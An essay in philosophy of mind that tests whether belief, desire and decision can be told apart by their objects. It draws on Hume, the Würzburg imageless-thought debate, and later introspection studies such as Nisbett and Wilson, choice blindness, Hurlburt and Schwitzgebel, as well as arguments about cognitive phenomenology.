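# Distinguishing Mental States by What They Are Directed At

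## What it means to sort states of mind by their objects

A farmer believes that it will rain tonight, wants it to rain, and decides to sow today. Most people would call these three different kinds of mental state: a belief, a desire and a decision. Philosophers disagree about what makes them different and how people tell them apart. An old proposal is to look at what each state is about, traditionally called its object. Aristotle used objects to define the powers of the soul, and a few contemporary philosophers hold that belief and desire differ only in what they represent.

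The farmer's decision fits the proposal well enough, since it is about sowing, which is something the farmer does. The belief and the desire are harder to distinguish by their objects, because both are about tonight's rain. Whether they can be distinguished this way depends largely on what "object" means, and philosophers have used the word in several senses.

### Objects, contents and attitudes

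Intentionality is the power of a mental state to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can aim at different targets. Having intentionality is different from being done on purpose. The farmer's belief about the rain has intentionality, although the farmer did not set out to acquire it. An intention, such as the intention to sow, is only one of many states that have intentionality, along with hopes, fears, love and hatred. Franz Brentano, who gave the idea its modern form in 1874, held that every mental state has it.

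An intentional object is what a state is about, whether or not it exists. People love Anna Karenina and admire Sherlock Holmes, though neither exists. *Intentional objects* (Crane 2001) takes from Gilbert Harman the case of the explorer Ponce de León, who looked for the Fountain of Youth. There was no fountain, but he was certainly looking for something outside his own mind. Likewise, if the night stays dry, the farmer's belief and desire were about rain that never existed.

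Intentional objects cannot all be ordinary existing things, because states of mind can be about what does not exist, and it would follow that some existing things do not exist. One could admit non-existent things as well, but Crane finds them too obscure to help. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that she could think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, though she could not hit such a man. It is hard to say what sort of thing would have no particular height. Crane argues that "object" works here as it does in "object of attention", where nobody could substitute "thing of attention". To be an intentional object is only to be an object for somebody, and intentional objects have no other common nature. Philosophers still argue over this. If Crane is right, we have to sort states of mind by what the thinker has in mind, rather than by listing the things in the world and dividing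 up the mind to match.

Content is the way a state represents its object as being. Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, gives a rough grammatical test: nouns and noun phrases pick out objects ("the rain"), while clauses that predicate something of the object express contents ("that the rain will come tonight"). Two states can share an object and differ in content. In Crane's example, one person thinks of Napoleon's exile on Elba and another of his exile on St Helena. Both are thinking about Napoleon, but they think different things about him.

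Some philosophers don't distinguish a mental state's object from its content. On the view that Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell made standard, a belief relates a person to a proposition, which is both the belief's object and its content, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. So what one philosopher calls a "difference of object" another may call a "difference of content".

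An attitude is the kind of state in which a content figures, such as belief, desire, hope or intention. In Massin's example, a person may desire that a tiger go away, hope that it goes away, or rejoice that it goes away. On the usual analysis, these states differ in attitude but not in object or content. Similarly, Crane says that a belief that it will rain and a desire that it rain both represent the world as one in which it rains. If that is correct, the farmer's first two states differ only in attitude, and a philosopher who wants to sort by objects has to find some other difference between them.

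Philosophers usually sort states of mind by their objects using a distinction between material and formal objects, which Anthony Kenny revived from the medieval schoolmen. The material object of a state is the particular thing it is about. The formal object is the aspect under which a state of that kind takes any object at all. *Intentionality, Knowledge and Formal Objects* (Mulligan 2008) gives the example of someone who fears a dog, where the dog is the material object of the fear and a future evil is its formal object. Ordinary actions have formal objects too. As Massin notes, a person can dry one carpet or another, but whatever they dry must be wet.

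For belief and desire the traditional formal objects are the true and the good. Applied to the farmer, the distinctions come out roughly like this:

| State | Material object | Content | Formal object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | tonight's rain | that it will rain tonight | the true |
| Desire | tonight's rain | that it rain tonight | the good |
| Decision | sowing today | to sow today | what seems attainable |

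The last column is the contested one. People often fear harmless things, so Massin, following Kenny, says that the formal object of an emotion can only be an apparent value, such as apparent danger. The same applies to the farmer, who may want rain that will wash the seed away. Mulligan pairs wishing with what ought to be the case and keeps value for other attitudes. Mulligan also warns that "object" has a narrow sense, which covers things like the dog, and a wide sense, which also covers truth and goodness.

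### Four principles of sorting

Sorting by object has three main rivals. The most familiar is sorting by introspective character, meaning how a state seems to the person who has it and attends to it. John Locke thought this was enough to identify desire. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, he wrote that everyone who reflects will find that desire is an uneasiness of the mind for want of some absent good. On this view, uneasiness distinguishes the farmer's wish for rain, which is a desire, from the belief that rain is coming, which is not.

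A second way to sort states is by the faculty, or standing mental power, that produces them. A state counts as a belief if it comes from the intellect and as a decision if it comes from the will. Locke describes this as the ordinary way of speaking in his time, and disapproves of it.

Most philosophers of mind now prefer to sort mental states by functional role, that is, by what typically causes a state and what it typically causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a state's kind depends on its role in a larger system, whatever its internal make-up. Seeing dark clouds, for example, tends to produce a belief that it will rain, but not a desire for rain. A desire for something, combined with a belief that a certain act will bring it about, tends to produce an intention to act, so a farmer who wants a crop and believes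 that seed sown before rain will give one decides to sow. Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, observes that philosophers have largely taken this account for granted because they have focused on the contents of attitudes and thought much less about what makes an attitude the type it is.

Another principle, that of object, treats the farmer's states as different in kind because they are about different things, or about the same thing under different aspects.

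In practice people mix these principles. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that people judge whether somebody else has an intention or merely a desire by the state's type of content, its function in reasoning, and its degree of commitment. Type of content is close to object, and function in reasoning is close to functional role. Locke also mixes principles when he uses introspection to identify the object of the will. He says that anyone who looks inward while willing something will see that the will concerns only our own actions.

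### Being a desire and being recognisable as one

So far "sorting" has covered two questions: what makes a state a desire, and how anyone, including the person who has it, can tell that it is one. Litmus paper is a good way to tell that a liquid is an acid, but turning litmus red is not what makes it an acid. Any of the four principles might answer one question but not the other. A functionalist, for instance, can say that a state is a desire because of its role, and add that people usually recognise their desires by how they feel.

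In *How do we know our own desires?*, Katja Grace (2016) describes longing for something with little idea what it is. To find out, she considers drinking some water, to see whether that appeals, and then moves on to other candidates. Grace infers that perceiving a desire and perceiving what it is a desire for are separate mental actions. Taken at face value, her account describes recognizing the kind of state before recognizing its object. It leaves open what made the state a desire, because a longing can have an object that the person can't name.

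### The argument for objects

The case for sorting by objects comes in pieces, from authors who had different aims. Put together, with "acts" as the traditional word for believings, wantings, decidings and the like, it runs:

1. A good principle for sorting states of mind must sort them reliably.
2. Introspection does not sort them reliably.
3. Faculties cannot do the job either, because people identify a faculty only through the acts that they invoke it to explain.
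4. The acts differ in their objects.
5. So states of mind should be sorted by their objects.

Premise (1) requires little more than that the same state get the same label on different occasions and from different competent judges. Schwitzgebel (2008) is the best-known modern advocate of premise (2). In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, he attacks the assumption that people know at least the basic features of their own current experience. His claim is about experience in general, but the argument needs the narrower claim that introspection is bad at telling kinds of state apart.

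Premise (3) draws on Locke and Aristotle. Locke ridicules explanations that appeal to faculties. When asked what digests the meat in our stomachs, people used to answer that it was the digestive faculty, which amounts to saying that "the ability to digest, digested". Explaining understanding by an intellectual faculty is no better. Locke objects mainly to treating the mind's powers as little agents that issue and obey orders, and does not deny that minds have powers. The point about identification comes from Aristotle's *De Anima*. To say what the power of thinking is, one must first say what thinking is, because the question of what an agent does comes before the question of what enables it to do so.

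Aristotle then says that before explaining the acts, we need a clear view of their objects, such as food for nutrition, the perceptible for perception and the intelligible for thought. Premise (4) starts from this claim. These objects are easy to tell apart. Locke similarly claims that the will's "proper and only object" is some action of our own. Neither Aristotle's examples nor Locke's helps much with the farmer's belief and desire, which share a material object. For that pair, premise (4) is plausible only if it concerns formal objects, or if the two contents differ in some way the ordinary "that" clause hides.

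The argument has gaps even if every premise is true. Premise (2) concerns how well people can tell their states apart, which doesn't establish what the states are. A colour-blind picker will do badly at sorting red peppers from green ones by eye, but the peppers still differ in colour. Likewise, a desire might consist in a certain felt quality that people often misjudge. Premise (3) has a similar gap. People may have to find out about acts before they can find out about faculties, but the faculties may still be real and distinct.

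A larger gap is that the argument leaves out functional role. The premises rule out two of the four principles, which leaves both objects and functional role. To reach (5), the argument needs a further premise that functional role sorts states of mind less well than objects do. Pearce tries to supply one, arguing that functionalism explains neither the different parts that belief and desire play in explaining behaviour nor people's knowledge of their own conscious attitudes. Objects also have to pass the test in premise (1). The fact that the acts differ in their objects does not show that anyone can reliably detect the difference, and a principle based on objects works only as well as people can identify those objects.

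### A weak thesis and a strong one

Conclusion (5) can mean two things, since "sorting" covers two questions. On the weak thesis, the object of a state is the best evidence of what kind of state it is. To learn whether a farmer has decided to sow or merely wishes to, we should find out exactly what the farmer has in mind and trust that over any report of how the state feels. Aristotle's passage supports a thesis of about this strength, since it sets an order of investigation. The weak thesis leaves open what makes a state a desire, so a functionalist could accept it.

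On the strong thesis, a difference in kind between two states is just a difference in object or content. Pearce's version, pure attitude representationalism, says that a desire differs from a belief because the desire represents something as rewarding. The farmer's belief represents that it will rain tonight, while the farmer's desire represents rain tonight as rewarding. Pearce limits the claim to occurrent attitudes, the ones active in a person's mind at the moment, and sets aside standing ones, such as the belief that 89 is larger than 5, which most people have without ever thinking about it. *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, by Pearce's doctoral supervisor, Mendelovici, also defends a representationalist view of the attitudes. The strong thesis is incompatible with the usual view that a belief and a desire can have exactly the same content.

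One clear pair of states that differ in kind but have exactly the same object and content would refute the strong thesis. The weak thesis could still hold, since good evidence can sometimes mislead, but it would be weakened if some other sign, such as what a person does next, were regularly more reliable. The strong thesis also does not entail the weak one. If belief and desire differ only in content, but contents are hard to discover, then the feature that makes a state a desire could still be a poor guide to recognising one.

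## Evidence that introspection misleads about one's own mind

Premise (2) of the argument is that introspection does not sort states of mind reliably. Psychologists and philosophers have collected many examples of people getting their own minds wrong, but only a small part of this evidence shows people mistaking one kind of state for another, which is what the premise requires. Suppose the farmer says that the sight of dry fields made rain seem desirable, when a neighbour's complaints did. The farmer is wrong about the cause of the desire. If the farmer takes the wish to be for rain tonight, when any rain this week would do, the mistake is about content. The farmer gets the kind of state wrong only by taking a wish for a belief, or a belief for a wish.

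### Hume's calm passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that people who go by how things feel mistake calm desires for conclusions of reason. Reasoning usually stirs up no emotion, he observed, and some desires are just as calm, among them benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good. People confuse the two because the sensations are "not evidently different". Hume used this to explain why so many people thought they had felt reason and passion fight over what to do, as earlier philosophers had often described. He held that no such fight can happen, because reason alone never moves anyone to act.

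That would be mistaking one kind of mental state, a desire, for another, a judgement. The farmer could make the same mistake, since a steady, calm wish for rain might easily seem to be a sober judgement that rain would do the wheat good.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Hume infers the confusion from his theory that only passions move people to act. He doesn't describe anyone who confused the two and later found out. A philosopher who rejects the theory can reply that the calm state was a judgement all along.

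Hume doesn't support sorting mental states by their objects either. He says calm desires are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling", which suggests that functional role is the better guide. In the same section he denies that passions are about anything, so on his official view they could not be sorted by their objects. He claims that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to an object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. But he departs from this view two paragraphs later, when he mentions wanting a fruit for its excellent taste and losing the desire once somebody convinces him that he was mistaken.

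### What belief feels like

Hume also tried to say how belief feels. *Of the nature of the idea or belief* starts with a person who says that Caesar died in his bed. A listener who thinks this false still understands it, and so has all the same ideas as the speaker. Hume concluded that belief must lie in the manner of conceiving those ideas, not in an extra idea such as that of existence. He thought that an idea could vary only in force and vivacity without becoming an idea of something else, much as a shade of colour can become brighter and remain that shade. So he defined a belief as a lively idea associated with a present impression (his word for a sensation or feeling). When two people read the same book, one as a romance and the other as true history, they receive the same ideas, but the reader who believes it conceives the events more vividly.

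The view that belief consists in vividness sounds wrong about many books, since a good novel can be much more vivid than an accurate history of the wool trade. In the *Appendix* to the *Treatise*, Hume withdrew the claim that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity, and wrote that he would have been nearer the truth had he said that they differ only in their feeling. *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* (Jacovides, 2024) treats the change as a response to a counterexample. Poetry can fill the mind with vivid pictures that nobody believes, while a belief reached by ordinary causal inference may come with no vivid picture and still move a person to act. On Jacovides's reading, Hume ended up holding that a distinctive feeling other than vividness constitutes belief.

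Hume tried to describe the feeling of belief with the words "force", "vivacity", "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", but admitted that he was at a loss for terms. He concluded that its proper name is simply "belief", a word everyone understands well enough in common life.

Hume was wrong about which quality beliefs have in common, but he did not mistake any particular belief for a fiction, and he never doubted that people can tell the two apart. People can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to say what is distinctive about it. Similarly, introspection might be good at picking out beliefs but bad at describing what distinguishes them, whereas premise (2) requires it to be bad at picking them out. Hume was also comparing belief with imagination, so even a perfect account of the feeling would not have explained how belief differs from desire.

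### Trained observers and imageless thought

At the beginning of the twentieth century several psychologists, many of them in Würzburg, Germany, put this sort of question to trained observers. Their chief opponent was Edward Titchener of Cornell University, who held that conscious thought consists of sensations, images and feelings. In *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes* (1909), Titchener warned his audience that he tended to think in images, then reviewed the German experiments at length.

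Karl Marbe wanted to know what has to be added to an experience to make it a judgement. His observers were professors, instructors and graduate students. In the first experiment, an observer lifted two objects of the same size and shape but different weight, turned over the heavier one, and then reported everything that had passed through his mind since lifting the second. In other experiments, observers sang back the note of a tuning fork, added numbers or answered factual questions. After eight series of experiments, they were astonished to have found nothing in their experience that marked a judgement as a judgement.

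Of the experimental findings, this one comes closest to supporting premise (2). Marbe's observers did not mistake their judgements for another kind of state. But either judging has a feel of its own, which these skilled observers looked for and missed, or it has none, in which case introspective character can't be what makes a state a judgement.

Henry Watt thought that Marbe had looked in the wrong place. Watt showed observers a printed noun and asked them for, say, a part of the thing it named. He proposed that the answer was a judgement because of the task the observer had accepted beforehand, which kept steering the response after the observer had stopped thinking about it. This was an early attempt to sort mental states by their causes. August Messer objected that a gymnast who raises an arm when the instructor counts is also following a task accepted earlier, and nobody calls that a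 judgement.

Other observers reported experiences that they could not break down into images or feelings. One of them, Orth, heard the word "mustard" and had a peculiar experience, which he could describe only as the suggestion of a familiar expression, before the word "grain" came to him. The Würzburg psychologists called such experiences *Bewusstseinslagen*, roughly "conscious attitudes", and counted doubt, hesitation and certainty among them. Orth held that many of the states that Wilhelm Wundt, the leading German psychologist of the time, had classed as feelings were really conscious attitudes and belonged closer to cognition. The two experts therefore disagreed about what kind of states these were, although some of their disagreement may be only about how to use the word "feeling".

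Karl Bühler went furthest, concluding that thoughts are basic elements of the mind, as sensations are. He read out aphorisms and difficult questions, waited for a yes or no, and then asked the observer to describe the experience. He relied mainly on the two most experienced of his seven observers, Oswald Külpe and Ernst Dürr. When Bühler asked whether our thought can grasp the nature of thought, Külpe answered yes after six seconds. He reported that Hegel's objection to Kant had suddenly occurred to him and that he had known precisely what it was about, without words or images. The word "Hegel" came up only afterwards.

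Titchener looked for imageless elements in his own mind and found none. His "feeling of but" included a glimpse of a bald crown and a black shoulder, which came from sitting behind an emphatic lecturer who was fond of the word. When he recognised a shade of grey, the recognition was sometimes a quiver in his stomach, and sometimes he could find nothing conscious beyond the grey itself.

Titchener's main complaint against Bühler was that the observers had reported what their thoughts were about instead of what the thoughts were. He compared this to the beginner's mistake in the laboratory of comparing the heights from which two balls were dropped instead of the noises they made. Dürr came to a similar view of his own reports. He decided that he had been putting his thoughts into words, much as anyone does in conversation with a friend, rather than describing them psychologically. If Dürr and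 Titchener were right, two of the most practised introspectors in Germany tried to describe their thinking and ended up naming its objects. That gives only a little support to the weak thesis, on which objects are the best evidence of what state a person is in, because knowing that a thought concerned Hegel's objection does not settle whether the thinker accepted the objection, doubted it or wished it were sound.

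Neither side could check an introspective report except by asking for more reports. The Würzburg psychologists could say that Titchener had overlooked something, and he could say that they had stopped analysing too soon. He conceded that observers in his own laboratory, who had found only sensations and feelings, might have been disposed to find only those. Messer told his observers at the outset to count as a judgement any thought process that a subject-predicate sentence would fully express, and they then found a relation of predication in their judgements. Yet the six observers, half of whom had already served in Watt's experiments, also used "judgement" for merely accepting or rejecting an answer, even a one-word answer. These trained observers applied the name of a kind inconsistently, which is the failure that premise (2) alleges, though Messer's instructions may be as much to blame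 as introspection.

Both sides sometimes claimed the same introspective report as evidence. James Angell, an American opponent of imageless thought, described the "tingling sense of irradiating meaning" that came to him with a word, and offered it as an example of imagery. G. F. Stout, who had argued for imageless thought, replied that this was exactly what he had been talking about. The dispute also extended to decisions. In *Imageless Thought*, Angell described a second form of the problem, the doctrine that a voluntary action can begin from a pure thought, without any sensation or image.

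In the standard history, which The Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006) retells, a long and inconclusive dispute helped to end introspective psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*, some German psychologists gave up experiments on thinking and turned to the study of persons and their differences. Two later works dispute the usual lesson. *Introspection and the Würzburg School* rejects the explanation that introspection was simply a flawed method, and observes that the school disappeared soon after its leading members died or separated. *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy* argues that the introspecting subjects agreed about imageless thought. On this account, the observers had similar experiences to report, and the professors disagreed about how to interpret them. The Angell and Stout exchange fits this account well. If the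 account is also right about the rest of the dispute, the dispute counts against the theories of the time more than against the observers.

### Reports about causes

Later psychologists compared what people said about themselves with outside measurements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed dozens of such experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. On this view, people explain their own actions by guessing at a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, and are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

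In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked passers-by which pair was the best quality. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

In an experiment from their review, people took a series of painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to go through it again. The experimenters gave some of them a good reason, that the research was important and would otherwise be wasted, and told others only that they were curious what would happen. People given the poor reason learned faster the second time and showed a weaker skin response to the shocks, as though the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain.

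In another study, people who feared snakes heard sounds that they believed were their own heartbeat. The beat sped up when a slide warned of a shock and stayed steady when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were not heartbeats, but they did not report less fear when asked.

Nisbett and Wilson reviewed studies in which researchers had measured both behaviour and self-report. In most of them, groups that behaved differently did not differ significantly in their reports. Few of the papers gave a correlation between report and behaviour, so Nisbett and Wilson asked the investigators for it. Three still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero.

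Most of these errors are about causes. The passers-by knew that they preferred the right-hand stockings but were wrong about why. The snake and shock experiments may also suggest that people misjudge how strong a fear or a pain is, or miss a change in it. That is open to doubt, because someone can be as frightened of a snake as ever and still take two more steps towards it. In another experiment, people changed their minds after writing essays against their own opinions, then reported that they had held the new opinion a week earlier. They were wrong about what they had believed, but they did not mistake a belief for a desire.

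Critics have also attacked the larger conclusion. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, call the review of earlier research selective and argue that the new data do not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what the experimenter hopes to find. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) returns to the stocking study and argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper who doesn't know that position influenced her choice may still know a good deal about how she deliberated. The objection seems right, and it limits how far the stocking study supports premise (2), since people can be aware of deciding without being able to trace what influenced the result.

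Much of everyday decision-making involves weighing several features against one another, such as the size, location and decor of a holiday let. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) note in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that little research has directly tested people's awareness of how they make these choices.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to make people explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps, including those they said only afterwards that they had suspected. When they missed a swap, many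 readily gave reasons for the choice, and some praised a feature, such as earrings, that their original choice lacked. The team called the effect choice blindness.

The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. In a supermarket, Hall and colleagues let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then served them the other one as if it were their choice, and the shoppers missed most of the swaps. In another experiment, they secretly reversed statements on a questionnaire about moral issues, and 69 per cent of people accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own.

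In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe carefully how they had chosen. Participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps after these interviews, but without them missed most swaps, as in the original experiment. Lack of attention and practice may therefore explain much of the inaccuracy in people's reports. However, the interview also gave participants a chance to memorize the chosen face, so the result doesn't prove that they were observing the choice itself.

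Choice blindness involves errors about content. A participant believes "I chose this one" after choosing the other, and then invents an explanation to match. Memory is at fault at least as much as introspection, because the choice is over by the time the participant receives the card. Nobody in these experiments mistook a choice for a belief or a wish. The results are still a problem for sorting mental states by their objects. If people can be wrong within seconds about which of two faces they preferred, they cannot always identify the object of their state by introspection alone.

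### Sampling experience at random moments

Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might report accurately if an investigator interrupted a process while it was happening, told them to pay careful attention and coached them in introspection. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Russell Hurlburt (1990) points out that his method does all three. His volunteers carry a beeper that goes off at random during the day. At each beep they note what they were experiencing at that moment, and they later describe it in an interview, which can take half an hour for one second of experience. He does not ask them why they were having the experience, or whether it was typical of them.

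The method revived the idea of imageless thought under a new name. In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe definite thoughts experienced without words, images or any other symbols. One volunteer, Abigail, was wondering whether a friend would turn up in his car or his pickup truck. She knew exactly what she was wondering but found no inner words or picture of either vehicle. Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found unsymbolized thinking in 22 per cent of the samples they collected from 30 students.

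Abigail's report counts mildly against premise (2). She classified her state as wondering, rather than expecting the truck or hoping for it, without any image or inner speech to go by. But Hurlburt had only her report as evidence, and the procedure would not have revealed the mistake if she had really been hoping for the truck.

Researchers still dispute how much to trust such reports, partly because different methods produce very different ones. Hurlburt (2018) compares two studies of whether people silently speak the words as they read. Moore and Schwitzgebel's readers reported doing so about 59 per cent of the time, while Hurlburt's own group put the figure at about 3 per cent, a gap he calls "a shockingly huge discrepancy". The studies differed in their readers as well as their methods, but it is hard to believe that both figures are close to the truth about readers in general, so at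 least one is probably badly wrong about a common experience. Inner speech is not an attitude, though, since a person can say "rain tonight" inwardly while believing it, hoping for it or dreading it.

### Schwitzgebel's argument

In his 2008 paper, Schwitzgebel argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect patiently and in good conditions. He supports this with cases, most of which readers can try on themselves.

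Many people say that they see a broad area clearly at any one moment. But if they stare straight ahead while somebody slowly brings a playing card in from the side, they cannot tell which card it is until it is very close to the centre of their vision. Similarly, people who picture the front of their own house soon become unsure how much of it they are picturing in detail, or whether the colours were there before they asked themselves about them. Schwitzgebel also considers whether thinking has any conscious character besides the images and inner speech that go with it. Philosophers who have examined their own thinking for years give opposite answers, so unless their minds differ enormously, some of them are wrong about their own experience.

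The case closest to sorting mental states comes from Schwitzgebel, whose wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger in himself, doesn't find any, and says so. He concludes that he was angry anyway, and that his wife could tell more from his face than he could by introspecting. He could have noticed the anger by looking in a mirror, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection notes, few people would call that introspecting.

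Schwitzgebel concludes that people know the world around them better than their own experience of it. For instance, he is surer of what is in the burrito he is eating than of how he experiences its taste.

One reply, from Hurlburt, is that people's inner lives differ more than philosophers suppose, so two conflicting descriptions may both be true. He and Schwitzgebel tested this by jointly interviewing a young woman who had carried a beeper. They published the conversations in 2007, still disagreeing about how far to believe her. Christopher Hill instead blames the concepts that people bring to the task. In *Presuppositions and Background Assumptions*, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2011) report his view that no method of studying introspection can be free of presuppositions, so researchers should give their subjects a better scientific vocabulary instead of trying to remove the presuppositions.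 The confused use of "judgement" among Messer's observers gives Hill's view some support.

In 2010, Tim Bayne and Maja Spener gave what seems to be the most damaging reply. They accept that introspection does badly on hard questions, such as whether thought has a character of its own, but point out that it does well on easy ones, such as whether one has a headache. Failures in the hard cases give no general reason to distrust the easy ones, just as failing to read a distant sign is no reason to doubt that there is a sign. For premise (2), it matters a great deal whether "Is this a belief or a desire?" is a hard question or an easy one. It looks easy in ordinary life, where the farmer would not mistake a wish for rain for a forecast.

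Schwitzgebel's cases do little to settle whether people mistake one kind of mental state for another. The cases of the visual field and the imagined house concern the detail of an experience, not its kind. The dispute over thinking is about whether thought has a distinctive feel. That matters for whether mental states can be sorted by their introspective character, but the philosophers on both sides can tell when they are thinking. In the case of the dishes, Schwitzgebel failed to notice his anger, which is different from misclassifying it. He would have misclassified it if he had noticed the anger and taken it for a cool judgement that the housework was unfairly divided. This is the mistake Hume described, and it is believable, but an anecdote about one evening is weak support for a general premise.

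So the only direct evidence for premise (2) is Hume's calm passions, the muddled labels in Würzburg and perhaps the dishes. All three involve quiet or borderline states, and in none of them does someone mistake a plain belief that it will rain for a desire that it should. They support a modest version of the premise, that introspection is an unsafe guide to what kind of state one is in when the state has little feeling attached to it.

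Establishing more than that would also be difficult, because to catch a person misclassifying a desire as a belief, an investigator needs some other way of telling that it was a desire. Hume used effects on conduct, and Schwitzgebel's wife used his facial expression. Nobody in this literature has checked introspection against the object of a state and shown that it gets the kind wrong. The existing evidence of introspective error nearly always relies on what a state does, which favours functional role over objects as a replacement for introspection.

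## Whether believing and wanting feel different

Oswald Külpe, one of Bühler's two main observers, held that people experience their own acts of thinking as well as what they think about. Dewalque (2017), in *Külpe on Cognitive Attitudes*, reconstructs his theory that thinking consists of acts or attitudes directed at sensations, images or intellectual contents. A farmer who judges that it will rain tonight would experience the judging along with the thought of rain, and that experience could be what makes the state a belief.

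Philosophers discuss this question as part of "cognitive phenomenology". Phenomenology here means what a state is like for the person who has it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* distinguishes two claims. The first is that thinking about rain feels different from thinking about snow, a difference due to content. The second is that believing it will rain feels different from wondering whether it will, a difference due to attitude. Sorting mental states by how they feel works only if the second claim is true.

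### The contrast argument

Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask their readers to think that rabbits have tails, and then to wonder whether rabbits have tails. Something stays the same, which they describe as the experience of holding that content before the mind. Something else changes, and they take it to be the experience of the attitude. They think nobody who pays attention can miss either. Spelled out, the argument is:

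1. Two conscious states have the same content but differ in attitude.
2. What it is like to be in them differs.
3. Accompanying images, bodily feelings and inner speech do not explain the difference.
4. So the attitude makes its own contribution to what the states are like.

Suppose the farmer hears a forecast and believes that it will rain tonight. A neighbour says that the forecaster has been wrong all week, and the farmer starts to doubt that it will. By evening the farmer has stopped weighing the evidence and just hopes that it will rain. All three states concern tonight's rain, but believing seems settled, doubting seems unsettled, and hoping seems to include some pull towards the rain. Anyone who recognises these descriptions has accepted premise (2).

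Pitt (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, uses similar comparisons to argue about content. Most people stumble over "The boat sailed down the river sank" until they learn that it means that the boat that somebody sailed down the river sank. Reading the same words then becomes a different experience. This change might come only from working out the grammar, so Pitt adds a sentence with easy grammar and obscure words, about the "rhodomontade of ululating funambulists". Reading it also becomes a different experience once the reader knows that it is about the rant of howling tightrope walkers. Pitt says explicitly that he is not defending a distinctive experience of believing or wondering. His examples help the contrast argument only a little, by making it more plausible that thinking has some feel beyond the sensory kind.

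The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Elijah Chudnoff. A reader meets the statement that if *a* is less than 1, then 2 − 2*a* is greater than 0, wonders whether it is true, and then sees that it is. The statement stays the same, but a reader who sees why it is true has also had a new thought, that 2*a* must be smaller than 2. The content has therefore changed slightly along with the attitude, which makes it hard to compare two attitudes while keeping the content fixed.

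### Images, bodily feelings and inner speech

A sceptic can accept premise (2) and reject premise (3). Eric Lormand argued in 1996 that a conscious thought typically has no feel of its own beyond that of the images, sensations and inner speech that accompany it. The farmer's belief might come with the words "it will rain tonight", said inwardly in a flat tone, and the doubt with the same words in a questioning tone and a frown. Hope might bring a mental picture of wet wheat and a slight lift in the chest. These could be the only differences the farmer notices.

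Pitt replies to the related view that thinking is just hearing words in one's head. A three-year-old could replay the sentence "muons and neutrinos are leptons" without thinking anything about muons. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with attitudes. The sceptic can agree that the inner words are not the doubt, and needs to claim only that their tone explains how doubting feels.

Horgan and Tienson describe someone working in a garage while talking philosophy with a friend. The person reaches for a tool that is out of sight in a cabinet, without putting its location into words, because the conversation occupies all their verbal thinking. Horgan and Tienson hold that there is still something it is like to think that the tool is there. The example illustrates belief without inner speech well, but it is doubtful that the belief is felt. The person is attending to the conversation and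 may feel nothing about the tool except their arm moving towards it.

Charles Siewert argues that when someone suddenly remembers an appointment, the mental picture and the annoyance come after the remembering, so they cannot be what the remembering was like. Külpe likewise reported that the word "Hegel" came to him only after the thought. A sceptic can answer that nobody is good at timing their own mental events when they are a fraction of a second apart.

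Pitt (2008) admits in *Intentional psychologism* that each side in this dispute finds its own view obvious, but he thinks such disputes can still make progress if people work out what each view predicts. His example is a cardboard disc turning on a spindle, where philosophers disagree about whether we experience its shape as constant or only believe that it is. If the constancy is part of how the disc looks, then giving up the belief that moving things keep their shape should not change how it looks. The farmer could try a similar test by counting silently, to keep inner speech busy, and noticing whether hoping for rain still seemed different from expecting it. If it did, inner speech would be a worse explanation of the difference, though imagery and bodily feeling would remain possible explanations.

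Dorsch (2016), in *The Phenomenology of Attitudes and the Salience of Rational Role and Determination*, argues that a judgement seems, to the person making it, to rest on reasons. His argument goes beyond asking readers to introspect. People asked whether one of their judgements is reasonable usually say yes straight away, and Dorsch concludes that they were already aware of the judgement as reasonable. He rejects two other explanations. One is that people infer the answer from a general belief that judgements tend to be reasonable, which he thinks is too elaborate, especially for small children, who rely on their judgements but lack the concepts for such an inference. The other is that the question simply causes the answer, which leaves it unclear why a judgement's being reasonable should cause anyone to think so.

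Dorsch leaves out a simpler possibility, that people think about the evidence again. When asked whether it is reasonable to expect rain, the farmer can look back at the clouds. Even if Dorsch is right, the feel he describes is a sense of what a judgement does, which is to respond to reasons and supply them. That sense can be wrong. In his own example, someone judges out of jealousy that a rival is mean, and the judgement seems to rest on reasons when it doesn't.

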